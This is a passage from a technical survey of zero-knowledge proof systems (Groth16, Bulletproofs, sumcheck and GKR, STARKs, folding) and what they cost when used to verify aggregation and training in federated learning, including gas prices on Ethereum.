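Pairing-based systems use a secret test point chosen in advance. During the setup, someone picks this point, a number s, and publishes the group elements G, s·G, s²·G and so on. As with Pedersen commitments, nobody can recover s from these elements, but the prover can use them to evaluate a polynomial at s in hidden form. For O(x) = 14x − 8, the prover computes 14·(s·G) − 8·G, which equals O(s)·G. The result is a single group element, however long the polynomial is.

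The verifier then has to check that L(s)·R(s) − O(s) = h(s)·t(s) without seeing any of these numbers. Adding group elements adds the hidden numbers, but the check also needs multiplication. A *pairing* is a function e that takes elements of two groups, with generators G and H, to a third group in such a way that

e(a·G, b·H) = (a·b)·e(G, H)

A pairing multiplies two hidden numbers. The product ends up in a third group, where nobody can pair it again. This allows only one multiplication, which is all the equation for the constraints needs.

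Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova introduced this way of writing constraints, called a *quadratic arithmetic program*, in 2013, and the Pinocchio system built on it the same year. A Pinocchio proof has eight group elements, and the verifier checks five equations with 11 pairings. Much of this is there to show that the prover used the same witness for L, R and O. Otherwise the prover could take the factors from one set of values and the results from another.

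Groth (2016), in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, reduced the proof to three elements, A, B and C, and the check to one equation with three pairings. This system is known as Groth16. Its setup picks four more secret numbers, α, β, γ and δ. Leaving out the randomness that hides the witness, the first two elements contain

A = α + L(s) and B = β + R(s)

If the constraints hold, L(s)·R(s) equals O(s) + h(s)·t(s), so multiplying out gives

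A·B = α·β + [β·L(s) + α·R(s) + O(s)] + h(s)·t(s)

The expression in square brackets is a sum with one term for each value in the circuit. The verifier computes the terms for the public values itself and calls their sum, divided by γ, P. The prover adds up the terms for the secret values, adds h(s)·t(s), divides by δ and sends the result as C. The verifier then checks that

A·B = α·β + P·γ + C·δ

with one pairing for each product except α·β, which is the same for every proof and can be computed once.

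The setup publishes its parameters in a form that forces the prover to use the same witness throughout. For each secret value, the setup gives the prover only one element, which mixes the value's contributions to L, R and O in the proportions β, α and 1. The prover can scale this element by the value but can't separate the three contributions. The divisions by γ and δ keep the prover from moving terms between the public part and the secret part. To hide the witness, the prover also adds random multiples of δ to A and B and adjusts C to match. A and B are then uniformly random, and the equation determines C, so the three elements contain no information about the witness.

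The verifier computes three pairings and one group multiplication per public value, however large the circuit is. With commonly used elliptic curves, the proof takes 128 or 192 bytes. The prover does much more work. For a circuit with N multiplications and M values, it performs about M + 4N multiplications of group elements, and finding h takes roughly N·log N steps of field arithmetic. The prover also needs a list of parameters. By Groth's formula, the list for a circuit with a million multiplications contains at least four million group elements, or about 240 megabytes with the curve that gives 192-byte proofs.

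Groth also proved that a pairing-based proof cannot consist of a single group element, and left open whether two are enough. His soundness proof covers only attackers who use the groups through their standard operations. He described this as an aggressive choice made for performance, and defended it partly by citing an earlier result that succinct arguments cannot be based on the usual kind of cryptographic assumption.

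The setup has two drawbacks. Anyone who kept the secret numbers could choose A and B freely, solve the equation for C, and forge a proof of any statement. The parameters also depend on the circuit, so a federation that changes its model or aggregation rule needs a new setup. Plonk (2019) removes the second drawback. Its setup publishes little more than the powers of s in hidden form, which work for any circuit up to a certain size. Its proofs are longer than Groth16's, but their length is still constant.

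### Inner products and repeated halving

Bulletproofs need no secret setup. Bünz and colleagues designed them mainly to prove that hidden amounts in cryptocurrency payments lie in a certain range, but they also work for any circuit. The prover first commits to all the factors and results. The verifier then picks a random number y, and the prover has to show that a weighted sum of the constraints is zero. In the example with two constraints, the sum is

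(2·3 − 6) + y·(4·5 − 20) = 0

If the prover had committed to 21 instead of 20, the sum would be −y, which is zero only for y = 0. Further random weights add the circuit's linear constraints, which specify how the multiplications connect, to this sum. The result is a single claim about an *inner product*, the sum of the products of matching entries in two vectors.

Sending the two vectors would prove the claim, but they are as long as the circuit. The prover instead folds each vector in half repeatedly. Suppose the vectors are (2, 3) and (4, 5), so the inner product is 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. The commitment to all of this is

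T = 2·G₁ + 3·G₂ + 4·H₁ + 5·H₂ + 23·Q

where the G's, the H's and Q are public group elements. One round of folding works as follows, with the numbers modulo 97:

1. The prover computes the cross products 2·5 = 10 and 3·4 = 12 and sends two group elements that contain them, E = 2·G₂ + 5·H₁ + 10·Q and F = 3·G₁ + 4·H₂ + 12·Q.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 2. Its inverse c⁻¹ is 49, because 2·49 = 98 = 1.
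3. The prover folds (2, 3) into 2·c + 3·c⁻¹ = 54, and (4, 5) into 4·c⁻¹ + 5·c = 12.
4. Both sides compute a new commitment, T′ = c²·E + T + c⁻²·F. The number it contains for the inner product is 4·10 + 23 + 12/4 = 66, which is also 54·12 modulo 97.

T′ is a commitment to the two folded vectors, with c⁻¹·G₁ + c·G₂ in place of the G's and c·H₁ + c⁻¹·H₂ in place of the H's. If the prover had put 24 in T instead of 23, step 4 would give 67, which does not match. The prover could change the cross products too, but it has to send them before it learns c, and any such choice hides the error for at most four values of c.

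Vectors with 1,024 entries need ten rounds. The prover then sends the one number left in each vector, and the verifier checks the last commitment directly. Each round adds two group elements, so the proof for a circuit with N multiplications has 2·log₂N + 13 elements. An earlier system by Bootle and colleagues needed 6·log₂N + 13.

The verifier's work doesn't shrink in the same way, because the verifier has to fold the G's and H's too, and there are as many of them as entries in the vectors. Bünz and colleagues measured this on one thread of a laptop processor slowed to 2 gigahertz. For a circuit with 8,192 multiplications, the proof was 1,248 bytes long and took 0.21 seconds to verify. For a circuit with 25,400 multiplications, which computes the hash function SHA-256, the proof was only 128 bytes longer but took 0.75 seconds to verify and 19 seconds to produce. Verifying many proofs together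 reduced the time for each additional SHA-256 proof to about 0.04 seconds, because the proofs share the G's and H's.

Anyone can generate the G's and H's by hashing a public text, so the setup involves no secret. Soundness depends only on the *discrete logarithm assumption*, which here means that nobody can find a relation between these group elements, though a large quantum computer could.

### Sumcheck and GKR

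The *sumcheck protocol*, which dates from 1990, proves that the values of a polynomial at many points add up to a claimed total. Suppose the prover has the list 0, 1, 2, 6 and claims that its sum is 9. It numbers the entries in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and uses the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

This gives g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 6. Any list has exactly one such polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

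In the first round, the prover keeps x₁ as a variable X and adds up the values for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. It sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 1. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1, gets 1 and 8, and checks that they add up to 9. It then picks a random challenge, 5. The polynomial equals 36 at X = 5, so the prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 36.

In the second round, the prover sends g(5,Y) = 16Y + 10. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36. It picks another random challenge, 3, and gets 16·3 + 10 = 58. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(5,3) = 10 + 3 + 45 = 58 itself. The two values match, so it accepts.

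A prover who claims that the sum is 10 can't send 7X + 1, since that gives 9. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 8X + 1:

| Step | True claim: 9 | False claim: 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 7X + 1 | 8X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Value at challenge 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Second message | 16Y + 10 | 21Y + 10 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 26 = 36 | 10 + 31 = 41 |
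| Value at challenge 3 | 58 | 73 |
| Verifier computes g(5,3) | 58, accepts | 58, rejects |

The false line 8X + 1 meets the true line 7X + 1 only at X = 0. If the verifier chooses 0 as its first challenge, the remaining claim is true and the prover can answer the rest honestly. The second round gives the prover one more such chance. The lie therefore goes undetected with probability at most 1 − (96/97)², or about 2.05%. In general, with v variables and exponents up to k in each, this probability is at most v·k/|F|.

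The verifier also has to reject messages whose degree is too high. Otherwise, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals 2 at X = 0 and 7X + 1 everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so the verifier would catch the prover only if the challenge was 0.

The protocol saves nothing with two variables, but with 20 variables the list has about a million entries, and the verifier needs only 20 short messages and one value of g. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol*, part of the documentation for the Jolt zkVM, describes this as reducing a sum over all the inputs to an evaluation at one input.

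Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sumcheck in 2008 to prove whole circuits, in a protocol now called GKR. It divides the circuit into layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer below. If V gives the values in one layer and W those in the layer below, then for the gate numbered z

V(z) = sum over all b and c of [add(z,b,c)·(W(b) + W(c)) + mul(z,b,c)·W(b)·W(c)]

Here add(z,b,c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. mul is defined the same way for multiplication. The right side is a sum, so one sumcheck turns a claim about V into claims about W at random points. The prover and verifier combine those claims into one and repeat the process for each layer, from the output down to the inputs.

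GKR suits neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is already a sum of products. The prover also only has to commit to the circuit's inputs, not to the values in the middle layers. But those inputs include the extra values from the previous section, such as the bits for each ReLU and the quotient and remainder for each rounding step. In Libra, which the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* covers, the prover's work grows only in proportion to the circuit's size, but the proofs are larger and take longer to verify than those of the pairing-based systems.

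Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge. The message 7X + 1 reveals that the first half of the list adds up to 1 and the second half to 8. Provers typically mask these sums by adding a random polynomial to g. When g contains the witness, the verifier also can't compute g(5,3) itself, which it needs for the last step.

### Polynomial commitments

A *polynomial commitment* solves that last problem. It is a short value that fixes a polynomial, and the prover can later prove the polynomial's value at any point without revealing the rest.

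One version uses the hidden point s from the pairing-based systems. Suppose the prover has committed to p(x) = x² + 1 by sending p(s)·G, and the verifier asks for p(3). The prover answers 10. This is correct, so p(x) − 10 is zero at x = 3 and is therefore a multiple of x − 3. Here p(x) − 10 = x² − 9 = (x − 3)·(x + 3). The prover sends the quotient, x + 3, as (s + 3)·G, and the verifier uses pairings to check that p(s) − 10 = (s − 3)·(s + 3). If the prover had answered 11, dividing p(x) − 11 by x − 3 would leave a remainder. The commitment and the proof are one group element each, but this version needs a trusted setup.

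Another version uses inner products. The value p(3) is 1·1 + 0·3 + 1·9, the inner product of the coefficients (1, 0, 1) and the powers (1, 3, 9). The folding method from Bulletproofs can prove that this value is correct without a trusted setup.

Many newer systems use a protocol such as sumcheck or Plonk's to reduce the circuit to a few polynomial evaluations, then prove those evaluations with a polynomial commitment. Designers can often replace one commitment with another, and the choice largely determines the proof size, the setup and the hardness assumption. Bünz and colleagues cite a system by Wahby and colleagues that combines GKR with a commitment that needs no trusted setup. The system's proof size and verification time grow with the square root of the circuit's size.

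### Hash functions and spot checks

The fourth family uses only hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, random-looking value. To commit to a polynomial, the prover evaluates it at more points than its degree requires, often two to sixteen times as many. It hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the last one, the root, is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, 20 of them for a table of about a million values. The verifier recomputes the root from the value and these hashes.

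For the circuit, the prover commits in this way to L, R and O and to the quotient h = (L·R − O)/t. The verifier can check at a few random positions that the four values fit together. But a dishonest prover could pass this check even when a constraint fails, by filling in the table for h with quotients computed point by point. The polynomial division then leaves a remainder, so the values in the table don't lie on any polynomial of low degree. The prover therefore also has to show that the table for h comes from a low-degree polynomial.

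It does this by folding again. Take p(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, still modulo 97. The prover separates the even and odd powers into 3 + 2y and 5 + 4y, where y stands for x². The verifier sends a random challenge, say 10, and the prover commits to the combination

p′(y) = (3 + 2y) + 10·(5 + 4y) = 53 + 42y

which has half as many coefficients. To check this step, the verifier asks for two values of p, at a point and its negative. At 2 and −2 they are 53 and −31. Half their sum is 11, which is the even part, and their difference divided by 4 is 21, which is the odd part. So p′(4) should be 11 + 10·21 = 221, or 27 modulo 97, and 53 + 42·4 gives the same. The folding continues until only a constant remains.

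If the original table is far from every polynomial of low degree, each spot check has a good chance of finding an inconsistency. If a single check misses the fraud half the time, a hundred checks all miss it with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Each check requires values and hashes from every round of folding, which makes these proofs much longer than the others. The recently disproved conjectures that some of Ethereum's zkVMs had relied on concern how much each check rules out.

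Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known system of this kind, the STARK, in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity*. They designed it to need no trusted setup and to make verification exponentially faster than the computation. They report that no earlier implementation had achieved both for general computations. In their demonstration, the police can prove that a presidential candidate's DNA profile does not appear in a police database. The proof reveals no DNA data, is shorter than the database, and can be verified faster than the database can be searched.

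Bünz and colleagues compared STARKs with their own system, Bulletproofs. For a circuit with about 131,000 multiplications, they estimated that a STARK proof would take more than 200 kilobytes at 60 bits of security, while a Bulletproof would take about one kilobyte at 120 bits. However, a STARK takes far less computation to verify, because a Bulletproof's verifier must work through the whole circuit. Hash-based proofs such as STARKs have become smaller since 2018 but still usually take tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

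### Removing the conversation

Except for the pairing-based proofs, everything above involves a conversation in which the verifier sends random challenges. This is inconvenient in federated learning, where a phone may go offline right after it submits its update. The conversation also convinces only the verifier who took part, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides agreed on the challenges beforehand.

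In 1986, Fiat and Shamir found a solution in which the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement and all the messages so far. In the sumcheck example, the prover would hash the polynomial g, the claimed sum 9 and the message 7X + 1, and reduce the result modulo 97 to get the first challenge. To get the second, it would append that challenge and the message 16Y + 10 to the hash input. The prover then sends all its messages at once, and anyone can recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks.

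Deriving the challenge from a hash works for any protocol in which the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover can't choose the challenge, because changing a message changes its hash unpredictably. Security proofs for the method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. If the hash leaves out part of the statement being proved, the prover may be able to adjust that part afterwards.

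Hashing also lets a dishonest prover try again in private. In a live conversation, the prover with the false sum of 10 has one attempt and a 2% chance of success. With hashing, it can try different false messages until it gets challenges it can pass, which would take about 50 attempts on average. Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller probability of error per attempt, usually around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸.

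Groth16 doesn't need this method because the hidden point s acts as a challenge that the setup fixed in advance. Plonk needs both the setup and this method, since its verifier also sends challenges.

### The families compared

In the table below, N is the number of multiplications in the circuit. "Grows with" leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

| Family | Proof size | Verifier's time | Prover's time | Setup | Hardness assumption | Sound against quantum computers |
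|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 3 group elements (128–192 bytes) | 3 pairings, plus the public values | Grows with N·log N | Trusted, new for each circuit | Pairing groups behave like ideal groups | No |
| Plonk with pairings | Constant, usually under 1 kilobyte | A few pairings, plus the public values | Grows with N·log N | Trusted, once for all circuits up to a certain size | Similar to Groth16, plus a random-looking hash | No |
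| Bulletproofs | 2·log₂N + 13 elements (1–2 kilobytes) | Grows with N | Grows with N | No secrets | Discrete logarithms, plus a random-looking hash | No |
| Sumcheck and GKR | Grows with layers × log N, plus the polynomial commitment | Similar for regular circuits, plus the public values and the commitment | Grows with N, plus the commitment | Depends on the commitment | Depends on the commitment | Only with a suitable commitment |
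| Hash-based (STARK) | Grows with about (log N)², usually tens or hundreds of kilobytes | Grows with about (log N)², plus the public values | Grows with N·log N | No secrets | Secure, random-looking hash functions | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

The last column concerns forged proofs, not privacy. Groth16 and Bulletproofs are perfectly zero-knowledge, so even unlimited computing power could not extract the witness from a proof. If a hospital used one of them today, a future quantum computer could forge new proofs in its name but could not recover patient data from existing proofs. Pedersen commitments hide their contents equally well.

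Some non-interactive proofs are much shorter than the computation and need no trusted setup. Bulletproofs and STARKs, both available by 2019, are examples, as are Halo (2019) and Virgo (2020). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) states that every existing scheme for succinct non-interactive proofs needed a trusted setup, and that avoiding it meant giving up some succinctness or non-interactivity. This was reasonable for what the survey called a SNARK, a proof of constant size, but not for succinct proofs in general. The shortest practical proofs still need a trusted setup, but a federation can now avoid it if it can accept proofs of a hundred kilobytes, which is small next to an update with millions of parameters.

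Some designers still choose Groth16. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses it in a federated learning system that records its work on a blockchain-like ledger, and nodes continue training while they generate proofs in the background. The paper argues against STARKs because their proofs are larger and require more computation. It leaves Groth16's trusted setup to an oracle, a service that supplies the ledger with outside information. Proof size is a good reason when many computers have to store and check every proof. The argument about computation is weaker, at least for the prover, because hashing takes much less computation than elliptic-curve arithmetic, and zkVMs such as SP1 and RISC Zero use hash-based proofs for their main computation.

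## What short proofs save the verifier, and what they do not

A verifier that receives a 192-byte proof usually has to handle far more data than that, because it also needs the statement being proved. In federated learning, the statement can include the new global model and information about every client's update. How much a short proof saves therefore depends on how long the statement is and on whether the verifier could have done the computation itself.

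### Reading the statement

Suppose an aggregator publishes a new model with 10 million parameters and uses Groth16 to prove that it averaged the updates correctly. If every parameter of the new model is a public value, the proof is tiny but the statement is not:

| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Proof size | 128–192 bytes |
| Statement size | 40 MB or more, at 4 bytes per parameter |
| Time to check the proof | 3 pairings |
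| Time to read the statement | 10 million group multiplications |

In *EIP-1108*, a proposal to change the prices of operations on the Ethereum blockchain, Salazar Cardozo and Williamson (2018) reported timings that imply about 6 milliseconds for three pairings. Their price for a group multiplication corresponds to about 0.23 milliseconds, so 10 million multiplications done one after another would take about 39 minutes. Software that handles many multiplications together is much faster, but the work still grows with the number of public values.

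In any proof system, the verifier's work grows with the number of public values, because it has to read each one at least once. Otherwise, a prover could change any skipped value without affecting the check. The verifier checks Groth16 proofs against a short key made from the circuit, and somebody also has to process the whole circuit once to confirm that the key matches it.

### Replacing the statement with a hash

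The usual remedy is to make the model part of the witness and put only its hash in the statement. The circuit then recomputes the hash from the secret values and compares it with the public one. The verifier still reads the 40 MB to compute the hash, but this takes well under a second. A verifier that already has the right hash doesn't need the data. For example, each client can publish the hash of its update, and everyone else can use that hash without seeing the update. The client should hash a random number along with the update, because otherwise anyone could test a guess about the update by hashing it. Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025) propose this for hospitals in *zkFL-Health*.

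This moves the work to the prover. In a circuit, the standard hash function SHA-256 takes about 25,400 multiplications for each 64-byte block, so a 40 MB update, which has 625,000 blocks, takes about 16 billion. Computing the average takes only 10 million constraints, one per parameter. Hash functions designed for circuits need far fewer constraints than SHA-256. Poseidon, for example, needs about 240 for every two field elements, so one update takes about 170 million with seven parameters packed into each element. An aggregator with 1,000 clients has to hash 1,000 updates, so nearly all the constraints in its proof would be for hashing.

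For a plain sum, additive commitments reduce the prover's work by avoiding the hashing. However, they increase the verifier's reading time, because the verifier must compute a commitment to the announced total, which again takes one group multiplication per parameter.

### How much work there is to save

Averaging n updates of d numbers takes about n·d additions. With 1,000 clients and 10 million parameters, that is 10 billion additions on 40 GB of data. A verifier that holds all the updates gains nothing from a proof, because checking that the proof concerns these updates would require hashing all 40 GB, which takes longer than adding them up.

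A hospital that holds only its own update can't redo the sum. With a proof, it can check the sum using 1,000 hashes (32 kB in total), the proof, and the new model, which it downloads anyway. It can also check that its own hash is among the 1,000. The main benefit is that the hospital doesn't need access to 40 GB of other people's data; the saving in computation is irrelevant here.

Some aggregation rules require more computation on the same data. Krum, for example, compares every pair of updates. A thousand clients form 499,500 pairs, so Krum does about 500 comparisons for each number it reads. Even a verifier with all the updates could save time by checking a proof instead of rerunning Krum.

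Local training has a much higher ratio of computation to statement size. Suppose a client makes five passes over 1,000 examples. In a simple network, each example takes about three multiplications per parameter, one for the prediction and two for the slopes. An update of 10 million numbers then takes 150 billion multiplications, or 15,000 per number. Without a proof, the aggregator would have to repeat this work for all 1,000 clients, which it cannot do because it lacks their data. The training data adds almost nothing to the statement, which contains only a commitment to it. A short proof therefore saves the verifier the most work on training, but the prover still has to prove all 150 billion multiplications.

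### A budget for one round

The following budget is for a round with 1,000 clients and 10 million parameters. The two proof sizes are examples of a very short proof and a fairly long one.

| What the clients send | Per client | All 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Update, as plain 32-bit numbers | 40 MB | 40 GB |
| A 32-byte commitment to each parameter | 320 MB | 320 GB |
| One 32-byte commitment to the whole update | 32 bytes | 32 kB |
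| A proof of 200 bytes | 200 bytes | 200 kB |
| A proof of 1.4 MB | 1.4 MB | 1.4 GB |

The form of the commitment affects data size much more than the length of the proof does. Committing to each parameter separately lets a client prove properties of each one with simple protocols, but the commitments take eight times as much space as the update. Switching to a single commitment saves 320 MB per client, while switching from the long proof to the short one saves 1.4 MB.

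A 1.4 MB proof is not unusually long for a neural network. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, zkLLM's proof of one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model is under 200 kB, while a proof from the vendor Attestable for a 31-billion-parameter model is between 4.6 and 8.3 MB.

The longer proof adds 3.5% to each upload, which would make little difference to an aggregator that receives the updates anyway. Proof length matters more when many parties download every proof. If each of the 1,000 clients checked everybody's proofs, they would download 1.4 TB in total with the longer proofs and 200 MB with the shorter ones.

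### Checking many proofs at once

The aggregator still has 1,000 proofs to check. For Groth16, each check is an equation of the form A·B = α·β + P·γ + C·δ, where A, B and C make up the proof and P is computed from the public values. *Batch verification* adds the 1,000 equations together and checks only the sum.

Adding the equations directly would be unsafe because errors could cancel. If one equation is off by 5 and the next by −5, their sum still holds. To prevent this, the verifier picks a random number r after receiving the proofs and multiplies the equations by 1, r, r² and so on before adding them. If the two faulty equations come first, their errors add up to 5 − 5r, which is zero only for r = 1. With 1,000 equations, a batch with a false equation passes for at most 999 of the roughly 10⁷⁶ possible values of r.

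All the equations share γ and δ, so the verifier can add up the P terms and the C terms and use one pairing for each sum. Every A·B still needs its own pairing, which brings the total to 1,002 pairings instead of 3,000. Processing the public values also takes less computation, since the verifier can combine them across proofs with ordinary arithmetic before doing any group multiplications.

Batching adds no work for the clients, but the verifier still has to receive all the proofs. A failed batch doesn't reveal which client is at fault. The verifier can split the batch in half, test each half and repeat, which finds one bad proof among 1,000 in about ten rounds. A hostile client could submit an invalid proof just to cause this extra work.

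*SnarkPack*, by Gailly, Maller and Nitulescu, lets an untrusted party combine the proofs. That party sends the verifier the random combinations of the A·B and C terms and a proof that it computed them from the original proofs. This new proof uses repeated halving, much as Bulletproofs do, so its length grows with the logarithm of the number of original proofs. SnarkPack needs no new trusted setup because it can reuse public parameters generated by the cryptocurrency projects Zcash and Filecoin.

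Gailly and colleagues combined 8,192 proofs in 8.7 seconds. The result was 40 kB, compared with about 1.6 MB for the separate proofs at 192 bytes each. Verifying the result took 163 milliseconds, compared with 621 for ordinary batching. They call their method exponentially more efficient than batching, but at this size it is less than four times as fast. The verifier still does some arithmetic for every proof, because each one has its own public values.

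### Proofs about proofs

With *recursion*, a prover proves that it holds other valid proofs. The verifier's check is a computation, so it can be written as a circuit. An aggregator can merge two clients' proofs into one by proving that both pass the check. It then merges the resulting proofs in the same way, and after ten levels a single proof covers 1,000 clients. If the aggregator also proves the averaging in the same circuit, the final proof shows that every update it used came with a valid proof.

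The difficulty is the size of the checking circuit. Gailly and colleagues cite about 15,000 constraints per pairing, so the three pairings for one Groth16 proof take about 45,000, and 1,000 proofs take about 45 million. Even these counts require specially chosen elliptic curves, because the coordinates of a curve's points usually belong to a different field from the one the circuit computes in, and simulating that field's arithmetic in the circuit takes many more constraints.

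Recursion can also prove a computation one step at a time. After each step, the prover proves that it did the step correctly and that the proof for the previous step was valid, so the latest proof covers all the steps so far. Cryptographers call this *incrementally verifiable computation*. The steps can be a client's training steps, as in Kaizen, or whole rounds of federated learning. If each step is a round, a hospital that joins after 1,000 rounds can check the entire history with one proof.

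### Folding

In the simplest form of recursion, the prover makes a complete proof at every step. *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, avoids this with *folding*, which merges two sets of constraints into one before either is proved. The prover makes a short proof only at the end, for the final merged set.

Take the constraints 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20 again, from two different steps. The obvious way to merge them is to multiply the second by a random number r and add it to the first. With r = 2, the left factors combine to 2 + 2·4 = 10, the right factors to 3 + 2·5 = 13, and the results to 6 + 2·20 = 46. But 10 × 13 is 130, not 46. Nova therefore uses a looser form of constraint,

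a × b = u·c + E

where u is a number and E is a correction term. An ordinary constraint has u = 1 and E = 0. Folding then works as follows:

1. The prover computes the cross term T = 2·5 + 4·3 − 20 − 6 = −4 and commits to it.
2. The verifier picks a random r, here 2.
3. Both sides compute u = 1 + r = 3 and E = r·T = −8.
4. The folded constraint is 10 × 13 = 3·46 − 8, and both sides equal 130.

If the second constraint were the false claim 4 × 5 = 21, T would be −5 and the right side would be 134, which does not match the left side. The prover could commit to a different T, but each choice would hide the error for at most one non-zero value of r.

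In practice each step has many constraints, and the verifier sees only commitments to the values and to T. These commitments are additive, so the verifier can fold them with two group multiplications, without knowing their contents. The prover can therefore include the verifier's part of the folding in the circuit for the next step. This adds only about 10,000 constraints, which Kothapalli and colleagues report is less than a tenth of what recursion with Groth16 adds.

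In tests on a machine with 16 processor cores, Nova took about 1 microsecond per constraint to fold steps of about a million constraints, or one second per step, and about 25 seconds to make the short proof at the end. A client with 1,000 such steps would need about 18 minutes, compared with seven hours if it made a short proof for every step. The final proof is 8 to 9 kB long, however many steps there are.

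A real training step would be much larger. One with 10 million parameters and 32 examples has about a billion multiplications, which would take 16 minutes to fold at the same rate, not counting range checks. The time to verify the final proof doesn't depend on the number of steps, but in the basic version it grows in proportion to the size of one step. A version with a different kind of commitment reduces this to logarithmic growth. The security proof covers only a constant number of steps, though nobody knows of an attack on longer chains.

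Folding is also limited in federated learning because whoever folds two steps needs the witnesses of both. A client can fold its own training steps, but the aggregator can't fold the training of different clients without their private data. An unfinished Nova proof also reveals the witness, so clients can't pass one along and each add their part. Each client has to finish a zero-knowledge proof first, and the aggregator can then merge those proofs by batching or recursion. The aggregator can fold its own work if it has the updates. Sharma and colleagues propose this to reduce the aggregator's memory use.

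If clients fold their steps and the aggregator merges the clients' proofs and chains the rounds, one proof can cover the whole training process. The statement being proved must also stay the same size as clients are added, or the verifier's work would still grow. The aggregator can arrange the clients' commitments in a Merkle tree and make only the root public. With 1,000 clients, each client then needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to confirm that the tree includes its commitment.

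Some parts of this design exist. Xia and colleagues describe VFT, a system for fine-tuning language models that can fold the proofs for separate steps into one. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove on two to four large graphics cards, and verification takes under 0.2 seconds. For federated learning, Rizzini and colleagues still list folding training steps as future work.

### Who checks, and what a public ledger charges

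In federated learning, the verifier may be the aggregator, the clients, an outside auditor or the public. An auditor benefits greatly from short statements because it may arrive long after training. Archiving every update from 1,000 rounds would take 40 TB and expose the updates to the auditor. Commitments to the updates take 32 MB, and one short proof per round adds less than 1 MB in total, or about 9 MB if the proofs are as long as Nova's.

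Several systems use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that anyone can check the proofs. A program on the ledger, called a *smart contract*, verifies each proof before it accepts a new model. Because all these computers repeat the check, the ledger charges for every operation. Ethereum measures this charge in *gas* and limits the total gas in each block of transactions. *EIP-197* (Buterin and Reitwiessner, 2017) proposed a built-in pairing operation because contracts could not otherwise verify zk-SNARKs within that limit.

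Under Salazar Cardozo and Williamson's proposal, which Ethereum adopted, checking k pairings together costs 34,000·k + 45,000 gas. A group multiplication costs 6,000 and a group addition 150. A Groth16 check on Ethereum takes four pairings, since the built-in operation can't use a stored value for α·β. This comes to 181,000 gas, plus 6,150 for each public value. The designs discussed above would cost roughly as follows, without the charge for sending data to the contract:

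| What the contract checks | Gas |
|---|---|
| One proof with one public hash | 187,000 |
| One proof with 1,000 public hashes, one per client | 6.3 million |
| One proof with 10 million public parameters | 61.5 billion |
| 1,000 client proofs, one at a time | at least 181 million |
| 1,000 client proofs in a batch | at least 46 million |
| 1,000 client proofs merged by recursion, with one public hash | 187,000 |

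The contract could also hash the 1,000 hashes itself. Ethereum's built-in hash function costs 6 gas for every 32 bytes, compared with 6,150 for each public value. But the prover would then have to compute the same function in its circuit, which takes many constraints because the function was designed for ordinary processors.

The federated learning system zkFDL puts a hash of each update in the public statement, partly to reduce the cost of verification. According to Rizzini and colleagues, it uses 1.4 million gas with 10 clients and 1.8 million with 20. Each additional client therefore adds about 40,000 gas, even though the Groth16 proof stays the same length. Checking an additional public value takes only 6,150 of that, so most of it presumably goes to sending, storing or processing other data.

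These prices may change. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (2026) still lists the same current prices for pairings, and its suggested replacements would make a check with four pairings about 5% cheaper. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will change what contracts pay to create and access stored data, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). This affects systems that store commitments on the ledger, such as zkFL, which pays about 20,000 gas to record 32 bytes. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported in late November that developers had not yet set a date for the upgrade on the main network.

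Hash-based proofs are a poor fit for such a ledger because they are long. Developers often solve this by making a hash-based proof first and then a Groth16 proof that the long proof is valid. The contract checks only the Groth16 proof. The main computation still uses the faster hash-based prover, but Groth16 brings back the trusted setup and the vulnerability to quantum computers.

Hospitals could also run a ledger among themselves to avoid the fees of a public one, as Sharma and colleagues prefer. Their ledger holds only hashes, commitments and proofs, so the hospitals download the model from elsewhere and compare its hash with the one on the ledger. This detects a wrong model. If the aggregator publishes a valid proof and then withholds the model, the hospitals know that a correct model exists but can't recover it from the hash.

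## Clients proving that an update stays within set limits

Proving a whole training step takes so much computation that several systems require clients to prove something weaker, which Rizzini and colleagues call update admissibility. The client keeps its update hidden and proves only that the update obeys a public rule. The rule may be that every entry lies in a certain range, or that the update's *Euclidean norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is below a bound. Such a limit stops a client from multiplying its update by 30 to plant a backdoor in a single round. The proof involves no training data, so the computation it requires depends on the number of parameters d and not on how long the client trained.

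### Range proofs and norm bounds

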